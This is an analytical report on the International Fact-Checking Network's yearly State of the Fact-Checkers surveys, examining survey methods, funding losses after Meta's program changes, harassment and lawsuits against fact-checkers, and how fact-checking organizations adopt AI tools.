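# The State of the Fact-Checkers reports: funding, harassment and AI in the world's fact-checking organizations

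## How the survey is made and what can be compared between years

The State of the Fact-Checkers reports present the results of a yearly survey of fact-checking organizations. These are newsrooms, nonprofits and university projects that check public claims, from politicians' speeches to viral posts, and publish their findings. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) has run the survey since 2018. It asks each organization about its budget, staff, income, working methods and the threats it faces. Since the edition covering 2023, it has also asked about artificial intelligence. The eighth and latest edition, the IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), covers the calendar year 2025.

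### The network and its code

The IFCN began in 2015 as a unit of the Poynter Institute, a nonprofit journalism training institution in the United States. It trains fact-checkers, makes grants, holds a yearly conference (GlobalFact) and decides who meets its standards, but publishes no fact checks of its own. It set down those standards in 2016 as a Code of Principles, which 35 organizations from 27 countries signed at once, according to a later IFCN account. That December Facebook announced that it would rely on the Code for its own fact-checking program, which pays fact-checkers to rate posts, so signing could now bring in money as well as improve an organization's reputation.

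An organization that passes is a signatory. The IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* commits signatories to non-partisanship, transparency about their sources, funding and methods, and an open corrections policy. A signatory must check each key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one exists. If it is independent of a larger media house, it must list every funder that supplies 5% or more of its revenue. The state, a party or a politician may not control its editorial work, but it may take public money if an assessor finds a clear separation. Independent assessors judge each application against 31 criteria, and the IFCN's advisory board reviews their verdict.

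These rules made it easy to look up a single organization, but few people knew what the field looked like as a whole. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a research group that has counted fact-checking projects since 2014, listed 149 active ones in mid-2018. The IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers* (2018) aimed to complement that list with totals for money and staff. It found that the field was small, with 42 organizations employing 229 people in total and 26 of the 42 having run on less than $100,000 in 2017.

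### Eight editions

Of the 57 signatories, those 42 were the ones attending that year's conference in Rome. The IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers 2019* (2019) drew on 75 organizations that were either signatories or renewing their status. By the *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2023* (2024), the IFCN was sending the questionnaire to every signatory, and 137 organizations in at least 69 countries returned it. That edition also introduced the questions on AI. The *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024* (2025) had 141 respondents in 67 countries, and the 2025 edition had 141 in 71.

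| Edition | Year the answers cover | When the IFCN asked | Organizations that answered | Share of signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2017 | April–May 2018 | 42 | 74% |
| 2019 | 2018 | April–July 2019 | 75 | – |
| 2020 | 2019 | – | about 70 | – |
| 2021 | 2020 | July–August 2021 | 86 | – |
| 2022 | 2022 | – | 91, 92 or 93 | – |
| 2023 | 2023 | January–March 2024 | 137 | about 80% |
| 2024 | 2024 | 22 January–7 February 2025 | 141 | 80.6% |
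| 2025 | 2025 | 3–15 February 2026 | 141 | 77.5% |

The titles of the early editions give the year in which the IFCN ran the survey, but the answers describe the year before. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【Global Fact 7研究】2020事實查核形勢報告* (2020) treats the 2020 edition's budgets as those of 2019. 何 (2022), in *【回顧與展望】IFCN全球報告*, reported that the 2021 edition asked about January to December 2020, and the IFCN gave the same dates in its newsletter. Poynter (2023), however, presented the 2022 edition as a picture of 2022. No edition therefore appears to cover 2021, and a trend plotted by the years in the titles would show the two-year gap between the 2021 and 2022 editions' data as one year.

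The table's count for 2020 is inferred from that edition's single academic respondent, which made up 1.4% of the total. For 2022, Poynter gave 93 respondents, the IFCN a year later gave 91, and a chart in the IFCN's 2024 edition has 92. Poynter (2024) put the number at 46, probably by mistaking countries for organizations. The three close figures differ too little to matter, but the discrepancy is a reason to check numbers carried from one edition into the next. A larger problem is that about 45 more organizations answered in the 2023 edition than in 2022, so a change between those two years may reflect the newcomers rather than a change in the field.

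The survey for the 2024 edition opened two weeks after Mark Zuckerberg announced, on 7 January 2025, the end of Meta's fact-checking program in the United States, as Poynter (2025) pointed out. Budgets for 2024 were already settled by then, but worries about money could still change, so answers about the "biggest challenges" of 2024 probably reflect some of the shock at the announcement.

### Who is missing

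The 141 organizations that responded were 77.5% of signatories, which implies that there were about 182 signatories and that about 41 did not respond. That response rate is very high for a survey, so sampling error matters less than any differences between the organizations that answered and those that did not. For example, 73 of the 137 organizations that answered the question (53.3%) said they received support from the IFCN in 2025. If those 137 had been chosen at random from the 182, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 4 points either way, half of what it would be for a sample from a very large population. They were not chosen at random, however, and the true share could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the other 45 received support, to 65%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, and the IFCN could check the answers to this question against its own records, but nobody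 can do that for most of the other questions.

The absence of closed organizations is a worse gap, because the reasons they closed bear on the survey's answers. In 2018 and 2019 the IFCN warned of a "survivor bias", since fact-checkers that have shut down do not attend conferences. The method note in the 2025 edition does not include this warning, though it was needed most that year. In *2026 census*, the Duke Reporters' Lab's latest count, Ryan (2026) found 10 new projects in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped publishing. One of those that stopped was Logically Facts, an Ireland-based respondent to the 2023 edition, which closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. Organizations that closed for lack of money in 2025 could not report in February 2026 that their revenue had fallen, so the survey, if anything, understates that year's financial losses.

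The survey also leaves out fact-checkers that never became signatories. Ryan counted 441 active projects at the end of 2025, so signatories made up roughly two in five, though the two lists use somewhat different methods. Lucas Graves, then a researcher at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, told Poynter (2018) that even Duke's census leaves out local newsrooms and broadcasters that check claims only during campaigns, and that they may produce "much or even most" of the political fact-checking people see. The survey therefore describes professional, certified fact-checkers and is a weak guide to fact-checking as a whole.

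The last two editions each had 141 respondents, but not necessarily the same ones. Unlike the 2018, 2019 and 2023 editions, they do not name their respondents, so outsiders cannot tell how many organizations answered both times. The share with 31 or more full-time employees doubled from 7.8% to 15.6% (from 11 organizations to 22) in a year when 38.3% of respondents cut staff and only 23.4% added any. The IFCN noted that the two findings point in opposite directions but did not discuss it further. Some of the large organizations in the newer group may not have answered the year before.

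Each organization gives one set of answers about itself, and the questionnaire accepts estimates for budgets. The IFCN describes no weighting, so a team of three counts as much as the fact-checking desk of an international news agency. This matters most for averages. If one organization has $50,000, all of it from grants, and another has $1.95 million, a tenth of it from grants, the average share of grants is 55%, but grants supply only 12% of their combined money. Because each organization answers once, the percentages count organizations, not people. The IFCN's 2024 summary wrongly says that harassment affects 78% of "fact-checking journalists", when the survey found that 78% of organizations reported some harassment.

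### A surveyor that certifies and pays

The IFCN grants and renews the status that makes an organization eligible to answer the survey, and it helps to fund more than half of those that do, so it is not a neutral pollster. The 73 organizations with IFCN support in 2025 had received grants, legal aid or travel money for the conference. Poynter's *Impact Report* (2026) says the grants totaled $2.6 million and went to 43 organizations in 34 countries.

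The IFCN has taken money from the companies it asks about. Its *International Fact-Checking Network Transparency Statement* lists Google, Facebook/Meta, foundations and the US State Department among its funders since 2015. According to Poynter's list of major funders, last updated in December 2024, Google supported the IFCN's grant-making, Meta paid for mentoring between fact-checking organizations, and TikTok sponsored the conference. An IFCN grant can therefore be indirect funding from a platform.

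Respondents have a reason to look well run to the body that certifies them and short of money to the body that makes grants. This doesn't show that the results are wrong, but the answers might make internal policies look better, and finances worse, than they are. The editions offer no way to measure either effect. However, an outside researcher would struggle to get four in five signatories to disclose their finances. The Code also allows a partial check, since it requires independent signatories to publish their larger funders.

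### Bases and changed questions

The base of a percentage is the group over which it is calculated. In the 2025 edition, the IFCN reports that 80.2% of organizations had individual staff members targeted, but the base is the 91 organizations that answered a follow-up question on harassment. Among the 137 that answered the main question, the share is 53%.

Budget and staff figures in that edition are based on 141 organizations, most other results on 137, and some follow-up questions on far fewer. The organizations that answer a follow-up are not always exactly the group it was meant for. Based on the survey's percentages, 77 organizations took part in Meta's program in 2025, but 85 answered the question on how much of their revenue came from it.

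Figures from different years are comparable only if the question is the same, as well as the base of respondents. In the 2024 edition, 28.6% of organizations named social media threads among their best ways to reach new audiences, but the option covered only X. A year later it also covered Facebook, Threads, LinkedIn and Bluesky, and 40.1% chose it. The IFCN warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. Removing an answer option can also distort a comparison. The share of organizations with no part in media literacy teaching appears to rise from 13.1% to 23.4%, but the older questionnaire had a separate option for those planning to start, which 12.4% chose. If those are counted as organizations without a program, the older figure becomes 25.5%, and the share falls slightly instead of rising.

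The IFCN noted the missing option in that case too. But it labels both older figures "2024" without saying that they come from the 2023 edition. In the actual 2024 edition, 9.4% were planning a program.

### The topic figures, checked

The same slip appears in the 2025 edition's account of what fact-checkers write about. The share of organizations checking elections and political claims fell from 90% in the 2024 edition to 87.6% in the 2025 edition, a drop of 2.4 points, or three or four organizations. The IFCN reports a drop of 8 points because it gives the 2023 share, 95.6%, as the share for 2024. The 95.6% appears in the 2023 edition, and Poynter reported it in April 2024, before anyone had answered a survey about 2024.

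The table repeats the check for each topic where the 2025 edition gives a "2024" figure. Its last column comes from comparing the published reports, not from the IFCN's raw data.

| Topic | 2023 edition, reused as "2024" | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | Fall as published (points) | Fall from the 2024 edition (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and political claims | 95.6% | 90.0% | 87.6% | 8.0 | 2.4 |
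| Public health | 95.6% | 92.1% | 86.1% | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| Social issues | 93.4% | 95.7% | 89.8% | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Climate science | 75.2% | 75.7% | 55.5% | 19.7 | 20.2 |
| Media reporting | 67.9% | 65.7% | 51.8% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| Historical claims | 59.9% | 58.6% | 40.1% | 19.8 | 18.5 |
| Technology | 58.4% | 55.0% | 43.1% | 15.3 | 11.9 |

All seven topics still fall, and climate science and historical claims still fall furthest. Most of the drops are smaller, and the one for elections shrinks from 8 points to 2.4. An 8-point drop would have been easy to explain, since 72 countries voted in 2024 and far fewer were likely to in 2025. A 2.4-point drop could simply reflect a different set of respondents.

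In one case the slip makes a change look smaller instead of larger. The IFCN says the share of organizations that focus mostly on political content rose from 11% to 19%, but the 11% is again from 2023. The share in the 2024 edition is 9.3%, so it roughly doubled.

Even the corrected falls may be partly due to a change in the question's wording. In the 2023 edition, the IFCN asked which topics an organization "covers". In the 2025 edition, it asked which topics the organization "did" fact-check in 2025. The 2024 edition prints a caption instead of the question, so it is unclear when the wording changed. A newsroom that counts climate among its subjects but published no climate check in 2025 would tick the box under the 2023 wording but not under the 2025 wording.

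## What the survey shows about money, platforms and harassment

In the 2025 edition of the IFCN's report, 89.1% of organizations named funding among their biggest challenges, more than twice the share that named any other challenge. The figure was almost the same a year earlier. Much of the worry is about one customer, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Threads.

### How Meta's program works and pays

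Meta's *How fact-checking works* describes the program as it runs outside the United States. Meta's software picks out posts that are likely to be false, for example because users flagged them or doubted them in the comments. Fact-checkers choose from these posts or find others themselves, investigate the claim, and rate it False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire or True. Meta adds a notice to all rated posts except those rated Satire or True. It shows False and Altered posts to far fewer people and Partly False ones to somewhat fewer. It treats near-identical copies the same way. Accounts that repeatedly share False or Altered content can lose the ability to advertise or earn money. Fact-checkers cannot remove posts, as Poynter (2025) stressed when Zuckerberg complained of censorship.

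Agence France-Presse (AFP), a news agency that takes part in Meta's fact-checking program, explained the payments in Dhaka Tribune's *How Meta's fact-checking program works* (2025). The fact-checker publishes an article on its own site, then enters the address in Meta's system to link the article to the false post. Meta pays only for articles linked to a post in this way. It does not apply ratings to politicians' posts, so fact-checkers earn nothing from Meta for checking them.

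An organization that needs the income therefore has a reason to check viral posts instead of politicians. In the 2025 edition, 78.1% of organizations named Meta's platforms as a main source of the false content they dealt with, compared with 59.9% for X and 59.1% for TikTok. The gap may partly reflect which platforms fact-checkers were paid to check.

There is some evidence that the program slows false posts. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported on a working paper led by researchers at Sciences Po in Paris. One of them worked as a fact-checker at AFP's French unit for 18 months and collected data on 944 false stories. The team compared stories AFP checked with similar ones it did not, and found that fact-checking can reduce a story's reach on Facebook. Part of the effect may come from users' own behavior, not just Meta's penalties. But AFP skipped some stories because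 it lacked definitive evidence or enough time, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### The end in the United States and the program elsewhere

When Zuckerberg announced the end of the US program in January 2025, he said fact-checkers had been "too politically biased". The decision affected contracts with 10 partners. Meta replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, which is modeled on X's system and lets users write the corrections. It began testing the notes in March 2025, then made them public and shut down the US program three weeks later, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026).

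The program still runs in other countries. In its 2024 edition, the IFCN expected Meta to phase it out worldwide by 2026, but Indicator confirmed that Meta renewed many of its foreign contracts through the end of that year. Meta often pays significantly less than before, so an organization can stay in the program and still lose much of its income.

On 9 September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, but not in Brazil. The company said it would start publishing notes and "transitioning" the fact-checking program once it was confident the notes worked, but gave no date. A spokesperson told Engadget that there were no changes to the program "at this time" (*Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, 2026).

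The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, responded that notes often rely on fact-checking and should not directly replace it, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The board had earlier advised against introducing notes in highly polarized countries or those with organized disinformation networks. The IFCN objected that the test includes several such countries, including Nicaragua, El Salvador and Venezuela. CIVICUS Lens' *Fact-checking is not censorship, but a tool to provide context and evidence* (2026), an early November interview with Franco Piccato, who runs the Argentine fact-checker Chequeado, still presented replacement as a future risk. For many partners, the more pressing question is what Meta will offer when their contracts expire at the end of December.

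Meta says it now labels twice as many posts a day in the United States as it did under the old program. But in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% on X. Mantzarlis is a former IFCN director, and the sample comes from a single newsroom. Meta's claim and this finding can both be true, because users may be correcting different posts from the ones professionals would choose.

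In the 2024 State of the Fact-Checkers report, 41.4% of fact-checkers said they would join a notes system on Meta's platforms only with funding, and 14.3% were open to joining without it.

### How much fact-checkers depend on Meta

The share of organizations in Meta's program fell from 79.2% in 2020 to 63.5% in 2023, 61.4% in 2024 and 56.2% in 2025. The IFCN attributed the early decline to new signatories joining faster than Meta was adding partners. That does not explain the latest drop, because the number of participants also fell, from 86 to 77. That loss of nine is close to the number of US contracts that Meta ended, though the IFCN does not break the figure down by country. Meta also funds many projects outside the survey. *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) counted nearly 160 projects in the program in early 2025, about a third of all active projects worldwide.

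TikTok's smaller program included 14.6% of respondents in 2023, 12.9% in 2024 and 14.6% in 2025, or about 20 organizations. In 2023 all of them also worked for Meta, so TikTok's program gave them a second customer but didn't diversify their income beyond platforms.

Meta's reported average share of fact-checking organizations' revenue fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, but the two averages are not comparable. Shares of revenue should add up to 100%, and the published averages for all sources add up to about 172% in the 2024 edition and 128% in the 2025 edition. The IFCN nevertheless attributes the fall to the uncertain future of Meta's fact-checking program and concludes that grants "replaced Meta as the largest revenue source".

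The most likely cause is blank answers. Suppose one organization gets all its money from grants and leaves the Meta box blank, while another gets half from grants and half from Meta. If each source's average includes only the organizations that filled in that box, grants average 75% and Meta 50%, for a total of 125%. If the first organization had entered zero for Meta, Meta's average would be 25% and the total 100%. The 2025 questionnaire included an instruction to enter 0% for any source that did not apply. If more organizations entered zeros than the year before, Meta's average would have fallen even if no organization's income had changed.

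TikTok's figures support the same conclusion. Its average share of fact-checkers' revenue fell from 11.9% to 5.1%, although slightly more organizations took part in its program. TikTok may have paid less, but the average would also have fallen if it included more zeros.

Both editions also report, in bands, how much of the organizations' revenue came from Meta, which allows a rough check. Counting each organization at the midpoint of its band gives an estimate of the average share for participants. For example, the 18 organizations in the 76% to 100% band in the 2025 edition each count as 88%. The average leaves out non-participants and the 10 organizations that were "not sure" in the 2025 edition.

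| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's average share of revenue, as published | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| Total of the published averages for all sources | about 172% | about 128% |
| Participants' average, from the midpoints of the bands | about 51% | about 49% |
| Lowest and highest average the bands allow | 44–57% | 38–60% |
| Participants in the bands above half | 49% | 43% |

By this estimate, participants depended on Meta about as much in 2025 as in 2024. The estimate is rough because the 2024 edition groups participants into eight bands and the 2025 edition into only five. The share of participants getting more than half their funding from Meta seems to have fallen somewhat, but some of that fall may not be real. The 2024 edition groups exactly 50% with the higher percentages, while the 2025 edition groups it with the lower ones, and 50% is a natural guess for anyone estimating.

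The number of participants did change. Multiplying the participation rate by the participants' average puts Meta's average share of income across all respondents, including those with no Meta income, at about 31% in 2024 and 28% in 2025, a drop of about 3 points instead of 11. Grants probably already made up a larger share than Meta in 2024. The 2023 edition found that about 87% of organizations had some grant income, and if that was still true a year later, grants averaged at least 39% of income across all respondents.

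Meta's payments may still have fallen, because Meta's share of an organization's income could stay the same if the organization's other income also shrank.

### Finances in 2025

In the 2025 edition, 45.3% of organizations reported falling revenue, up from 15.6% the year before. The IFCN blames Meta's decision and the end of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had supported media in much of the world.

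The IFCN also asked organizations for the first time to describe their financial position. Of the 137 that answered, 67.2% chose "vulnerable" and 8.8% (12 organizations) chose "in crisis". The report's headline figure of 76% combines these two answers, which describe very different situations. An organization in crisis had trouble meeting payroll, a large deficit or the prospect of closing within six months. A vulnerable one was still operating but had a weakness such as short grants, thin reserves or a single main funder. By that definition, most fact-checkers might have been vulnerable in earlier years too, since 56.9% drew at least half of their 2025 income from one source.

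*Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026) reports, for example, that Meta was the main source of revenue for the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center. The center's founder, Dulamkhorloo Baatar, also leads a journalism center that lost USAID money. To keep going, the fact-checkers worked with private companies and helped the police counter scams. Baatar said they protected their editorial independence, but earning money from the police is awkward for people whose job includes checking officials.

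The change is clearest in staffing. The share of organizations that cut full-time staff rose from 5.8% in 2023 to 14.9% in 2024 and 38.3% in 2025. When the IFCN asked organizations in early 2025 what the end of Meta's US program would mean for them, 29.3% expected to cut staff, a smaller share than eventually did.

Budgets are harder to read.

| Yearly budget | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
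| Up to $20,000 | 10.2% | 11.3% | 14.2% |
| $20,000–$100,000 | 27.7% | 29.1% | 22.7% |
| $100,001–$500,000 | 35.0% | 31.2% | 37.6% |
| $500,000–$999,999 | 15.3% | 17.0% | 8.5% |
| $1 million or more | 11.7% | 11.3% | 17.0% |

The IFCN sees more organizations in the lowest and highest dollar ranges and fewer in the middle. The number between $500,000 and $1 million fell from 24 to 12, while the number with $1 million or more rose from 16 to 24 in a year of widespread losses. The lowest group also grew, but the second-lowest shrank by more, so the share of organizations below $100,000 fell from 40.4% to 36.9%. As with the jump in large teams, a change in which organizations answered could explain much of this.

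Despite the cuts, 62% of organizations said their audience grew in 2025, and 13.9% said it shrank. These figures are self-reported, and viewing a short video is not the same as reading an article. Baatar thought fact-checkers try harder to reach an audience when they are in "survival mode". A larger audience brings in little money directly, since 96.4% of organizations put none of their fact checks behind a paywall.

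Peter Erdelyi, a media executive in Budapest, addressed this problem at the IFCN's GlobalFact 2026 conference in Vilnius in June. He said that fact-checkers have long thought of their work as a public good, and that public goods struggle to find stable funding once governments and charities pull back. His suggestions included monitoring misinformation for insurers and training staff at clinics (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*). Of the 20 organizations Erdelyi had studied, only two or three relied on donations alone. The technology platforms stayed away from the conference, and the IFCN's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, publicly invited them back.

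### Closures

The Duke Reporters' Lab's census, which unlike the survey also counts closures, shows that the number of projects fell from a peak of 464 at the end of 2024 to 441 a year later. Ryan notes that closures had never before outnumbered launches three to one, as they did in 2025. By 1 June 2026, the total had fallen to 437.

The losses were spread fairly evenly across Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas. The number of projects in the United States, the only country where Meta had ended its program, fell from 65 to 61. The end of that program therefore cannot directly explain most of the closures, though smaller payments abroad and the loss of USAID money may have contributed.

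The number of active projects fell by a net 5% in a year, a much smaller drop than the survey's answers about money might suggest. There are still more than twice as many projects as in 2016. But the census counts active projects regardless of staff size, so it doesn't show the staff cuts. Output also fell a little. According to Ryan, fact-checkers published about 38,000 articles with ClaimReview, a tag that helps search engines recognize fact checks, in the first five months of 2025, down from about 40,500 in the same period a year earlier.

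### Harassment

The share of organizations reporting harassment or threats fell from 78% in 2024 (108 organizations) to 65% in 2025 (89 organizations). The IFCN's reports give different figures for 2023. The text of the 2023 edition gives 72%, but that counts only organizations with online harassment and no physical threats. Adding those with physical threats, shown in the same edition's chart, brings the figure to 80%. The 2024 edition gives 82% for 2023. The 2023 chart is the best guide, and it suggests that the share barely changed between 2023 and 2024, then fell by about 13 points in 2025.

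The reason is unclear, but organizations may have applied a different standard. The 2024 chart explicitly counts online comments as harassment, while the 2025 edition does not include the wording of its question. In the 2025 edition, 24.1% of all respondents said harassment became more frequent that year. The IFCN takes this to mean that pressure grew for "the organizations most exposed", but an organization that went from one threat to three could also report an increase. The edition does not include the number that saw a decrease.

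Physical threats are rarer. About 8% of organizations (11) reported them in 2023 and 11.5% (16) in 2024. The 2025 edition gives no comparable figure. Most harassment happens online. Among the organizations that reported harassment in 2025, 58.7% received it through Facebook, 52.2% by email and 47.8% on X. In the 2024 edition, 8.8% reported harassment in person.

Harassment has severe consequences for a few people. Ryan recounts that Rosie Pioth, the founder of Fact-Check Congo, fled the Republic of the Congo without her family after receiving threats over her reporting on the anniversary of a 1982 airport bombing.

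The share of organizations offering staff no support in dealing with harassment fell from 21.6% to 12.4%, and the share offering mental health support rose from 48.5% to 59.9%. The share offering legal help stayed at about 58%. But the share with security measures fell from 55.2% to 48.2%, and 44.5% of organizations still had no formal harassment policy.

### Lawsuits, government pressure and cyberattacks

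The share of organizations reporting lawsuits rose from 16.4% in 2024 to 20.4% in 2025. That is an increase of about five organizations, too few to establish a trend, especially since the 2023 figure was 17%. But even a weak lawsuit can threaten an organization with a tiny budget, because the organization must pay for its defense.

In the survey, 29.2% of organizations said that government authorities had pressured them, restricted them or interfered with their work. Those terms could cover anything from an angry phone call to a blocked website. The question was new, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

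Foreign governments can also put pressure on fact-checkers. On 2 December 2025, the US State Department told its visa officers to look for grounds to reject skilled-worker visa applicants who had been complicit in "censorship" of Americans. Officers were to search résumés for work that included fact-checking, according to *Censored and/or Fact Checked* (Molloy, 2026). At GlobalFact 2026, the keynote speaker Nina Jankowicz, who briefly led a US government board on disinformation, criticized visa denials for researchers and what she called punitive investigations in Congress, Jacobson reported.

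Slightly more organizations reported cyberattacks in 2025 than in 2024 (40, up from 39), although the IFCN reports a fall from 36% to 29.2%. The reported fall is a counting error, because the 2024 figure includes the 8.6% of organizations that were "not sure" whether anyone had attacked them, while the 2025 figure includes only those that answered yes. Without the unsure organizations, the 2024 figure is 27.9%. In the IFCN's 2024 chart, this consists of 19.3% that had prevented an attack from causing disruption and 8.6% that had suffered partial disruption. The number of organizations whose work was disrupted rose from 12 in 2024 to 14 in 2025.

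## How fact-checkers use AI: survey answers and interviews

In the IFCN's 2025 edition, only 7 of 137 organizations said they did not use AI. Most of the others used it for research, and very few expected it to lead their work. The survey has no figures for monitoring, transcription or claim detection (picking out the statements that can and should be checked), although fact-checkers began automating these tasks years before ChatGPT came out. Interviews with fact-checkers and accounts by the organizations that build the tools fill part of this gap.

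### Three years of survey answers

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for research | 55% | 53.6% | 77.4% |
| Do not use AI at all | – | 20.0% | 5.1% |
| Have guidelines for AI | 16.1% | 32% | 50.4% |
| Are developing guidelines | 31.4% | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Expect AI to lead the work within three years | – | 12.9% | 5.8% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The 2023 research figure covers generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video), while the later figures cover AI tools in general. The IFCN also broadened the answer option from "preliminary research" in 2024 to "research or information gathering" in 2025, which may explain some of the 24-point jump.

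The evidence for a fall in non-users has a similar weakness. *Outsourcing, Augmenting, or Complicating* (Dierickx, Sirén-Heikel and Lindén, 2024), a study of the Nordic countries, found that many fact-checkers did not know whether their everyday tools contained AI. The 2025 questionnaire listed translation as a use, and 55.5% ticked it. The 2024 questionnaire did not list it, so an organization that used AI only to translate might have answered "not at all".

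The number of organizations that have made AI a regular part of their work is even harder to determine. In the 2025 edition, 53.3% of organizations said they had integrated AI tools into their workflows, and the IFCN put the figure at 30% a year earlier. But the 2024 edition contains no question or chart that supports the 30%, so the size of the rise is uncertain. Many organizations also use AI without calling it integrated. In 2025, 130 used it for something, but only 73 said they had integrated it. Another 38 had tested tools without adopting them.

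Ethical or editorial concerns were the most common obstacle in 2025, at 54%, followed by high costs (48.9%), a lack of reliable tools (44.5%), poor support for languages other than English (36.5%) and a lack of technical expertise (35%). The IFCN says some of these problems grew, since ethical concerns were at 48.5% the year before. However, 12.7% of organizations in 2024 chose "not applicable" because they had not considered AI. Excluding them, 55.6% had ethical concerns in 2024, slightly more than in 2025, and the only large change was in the share reporting a lack of expertise, which fell from 47% to 35%.

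The drop in organizations expecting AI to take the lead is also doubtful. The 2024 answers add up to 109.7%, so some organizations must have chosen more than one. All four published percentages are consistent with 124 respondents, which would mean 16 expected AI to lead, compared with 8 of 137 in 2025. If the 2025 question allowed only one answer, that alone could have lowered the number. A supporting role was the most common expectation in both years, at 66.9% in 2024 and 73% in 2025.

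### Guidelines and what readers learn

In the 2023 edition, 98% of organizations wanted the IFCN to lead an effort to recommend guidelines for AI. By 2025, half had their own guidelines.

The IFCN reports that 79.8% of organizations with guidelines included ethical standards such as disclosure, up from 62.5% in 2024. But in both years, more organizations must have answered this question than had guidelines. At least 84 must have answered to produce the 79.8% figure, and only 69 said they had guidelines. In 2024, at least 64 must have answered, and 45 had guidelines. Organizations still drafting their rules probably answered too, and some may have described what they planned to include.

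The 2025 edition adds that openness to readers "still lagged behind internal policy". Of the 130 organizations that answered the question on disclosure, 52 (40%) said they told readers when they had used AI significantly to produce a fact check. Only 6 (4.6%) said they did not, and 67 (51.5%) said the question did not apply to them. Among the 58 that answered yes or no, about 90% disclosed their use of AI, compared with about 74% (23 of 31) in 2024. By this measure, most organizations that use AI significantly tell readers, and the share seems to be rising, though the 2024 question covered only writing.

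However, each organization decides for itself what counts as significant. About 106 used AI for research in 2025, but only 58 answered yes or no to the question on disclosure. Readers may never learn that a chatbot summarized a court ruling or suggested which expert to call.

### What three interview studies found

For *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (2026), Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts interviewed 29 fact-checkers from 28 organizations, which together operate in 41 countries. Some used existing chatbots, while others had built their own systems, including chatbots that answer the public's questions. They treated the models as assistants and left important decisions to people. According to a second article based on the same interviews, *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026), the fact-checkers used AI to transcribe, summarize, gather evidence and find earlier fact checks.

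These interviews, held between May and September 2025, are the most recent of the three studies. The researchers interviewed only fact-checkers who already used generative AI, and held all the interviews in English. The study can therefore show the range of uses and problems among these users, but not how common they are among fact-checkers in general. It may also understate problems with other languages.

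*Mapping AI uses and perceptions in fact-checking organisations in Mediterranean Europe* (Cuartielles, 2026) covers 19 of the 21 eligible organizations in France, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece, which makes it nearly a census of certified fact-checkers there. All 19 used AI or had used it in the past. They relied on it most to monitor the media and examine images, then to transcribe and translate, and least to distribute their work. At Ellinika Hoaxes in Greece and Les Surligneurs in France, individual fact-checkers tried out tools on their own. Habits like these could explain why so many organizations in the survey use AI without having integrated it.

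Seven of the 19 organizations had built their own tools, and all seven employed engineers to do so. None of the ten organizations without engineers had built one. The interviews took place from May to July 2024, so the choice of tools has probably changed since, but the need for engineers may have changed less.

The Nordic study by Dierickx and colleagues covered 17 people at four organizations. The researchers interviewed 14 of them in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They spoke to only six people about generative AI, in the winter of 2023–24, for between 4 and 12 minutes each. The Danish organization did not allow generative AI to gather evidence. The Norwegian one used ChatGPT to help write code, chart data and brainstorm, and the Swedish one hardly used such tools. Six short conversations can't establish what is typical, but they show that four organizations in regular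 contact with each other had adopted different rules.

Wolfe and Mitra found similar differences in an earlier international study of 38 employees at 29 organizations, *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking* (2024). According to a summary by Dierickx and colleagues, the use of generative AI depended on each organization's infrastructure and the work its fact-checkers did.

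### One speech, from transcript to fact check

Suppose a British minister tells Parliament that hospital waiting lists in England fell by 200,000 last year and will fall again next year. *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, explains how the charity's software would handle such a speech.

The software monitors newspapers, broadcasts, online videos, social media and the official record of Parliament. On a typical weekday it processes about a third of a million sentences. It also transcribes live events as people speak, so that fact-checkers can search the text and share it with colleagues. Chequeado in Argentina has been developing a similar tool, Chequeabot, since 2016, and seven other organizations also use it. Sohr and Piccato (2024), both of Chequeado, wrote that it had reduced transcription time by 90% and let one person do work that used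 to take six.

Claim detection comes next. In 2019 Full Fact's engineers adapted BERT, a Google language model, to label claims by type, according to the IFCN's newsletter of November 2025. They trained it on tens of thousands of examples labeled by people. Among other things, the model removes predictions, which Full Fact says fact-checkers usually ignore because nobody can verify them. It therefore removes the minister's promise about next year and keeps the claim about last year. This filter reduces hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands.

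Other models identify who made each claim and score how likely it is to be worth checking. Every morning, Full Fact's staff see the highest-scoring claims, sorted by topic. More recently, Full Fact has added generative models that estimate how much harm a claim could do. Maldita, a Spanish fact-checker, has developed a similar system with Full Fact, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026).

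Newtral, also in Spain, told Cuartielles that AI had cut the time it spent finding factual claims by about 72%. Like Chequeado's, this figure comes from the organization that built the tool. Both figures measure speed, not how often the software misses important claims. Fact-checkers notice when it shows them a trivial claim, but they may never learn of an important one that it discarded.

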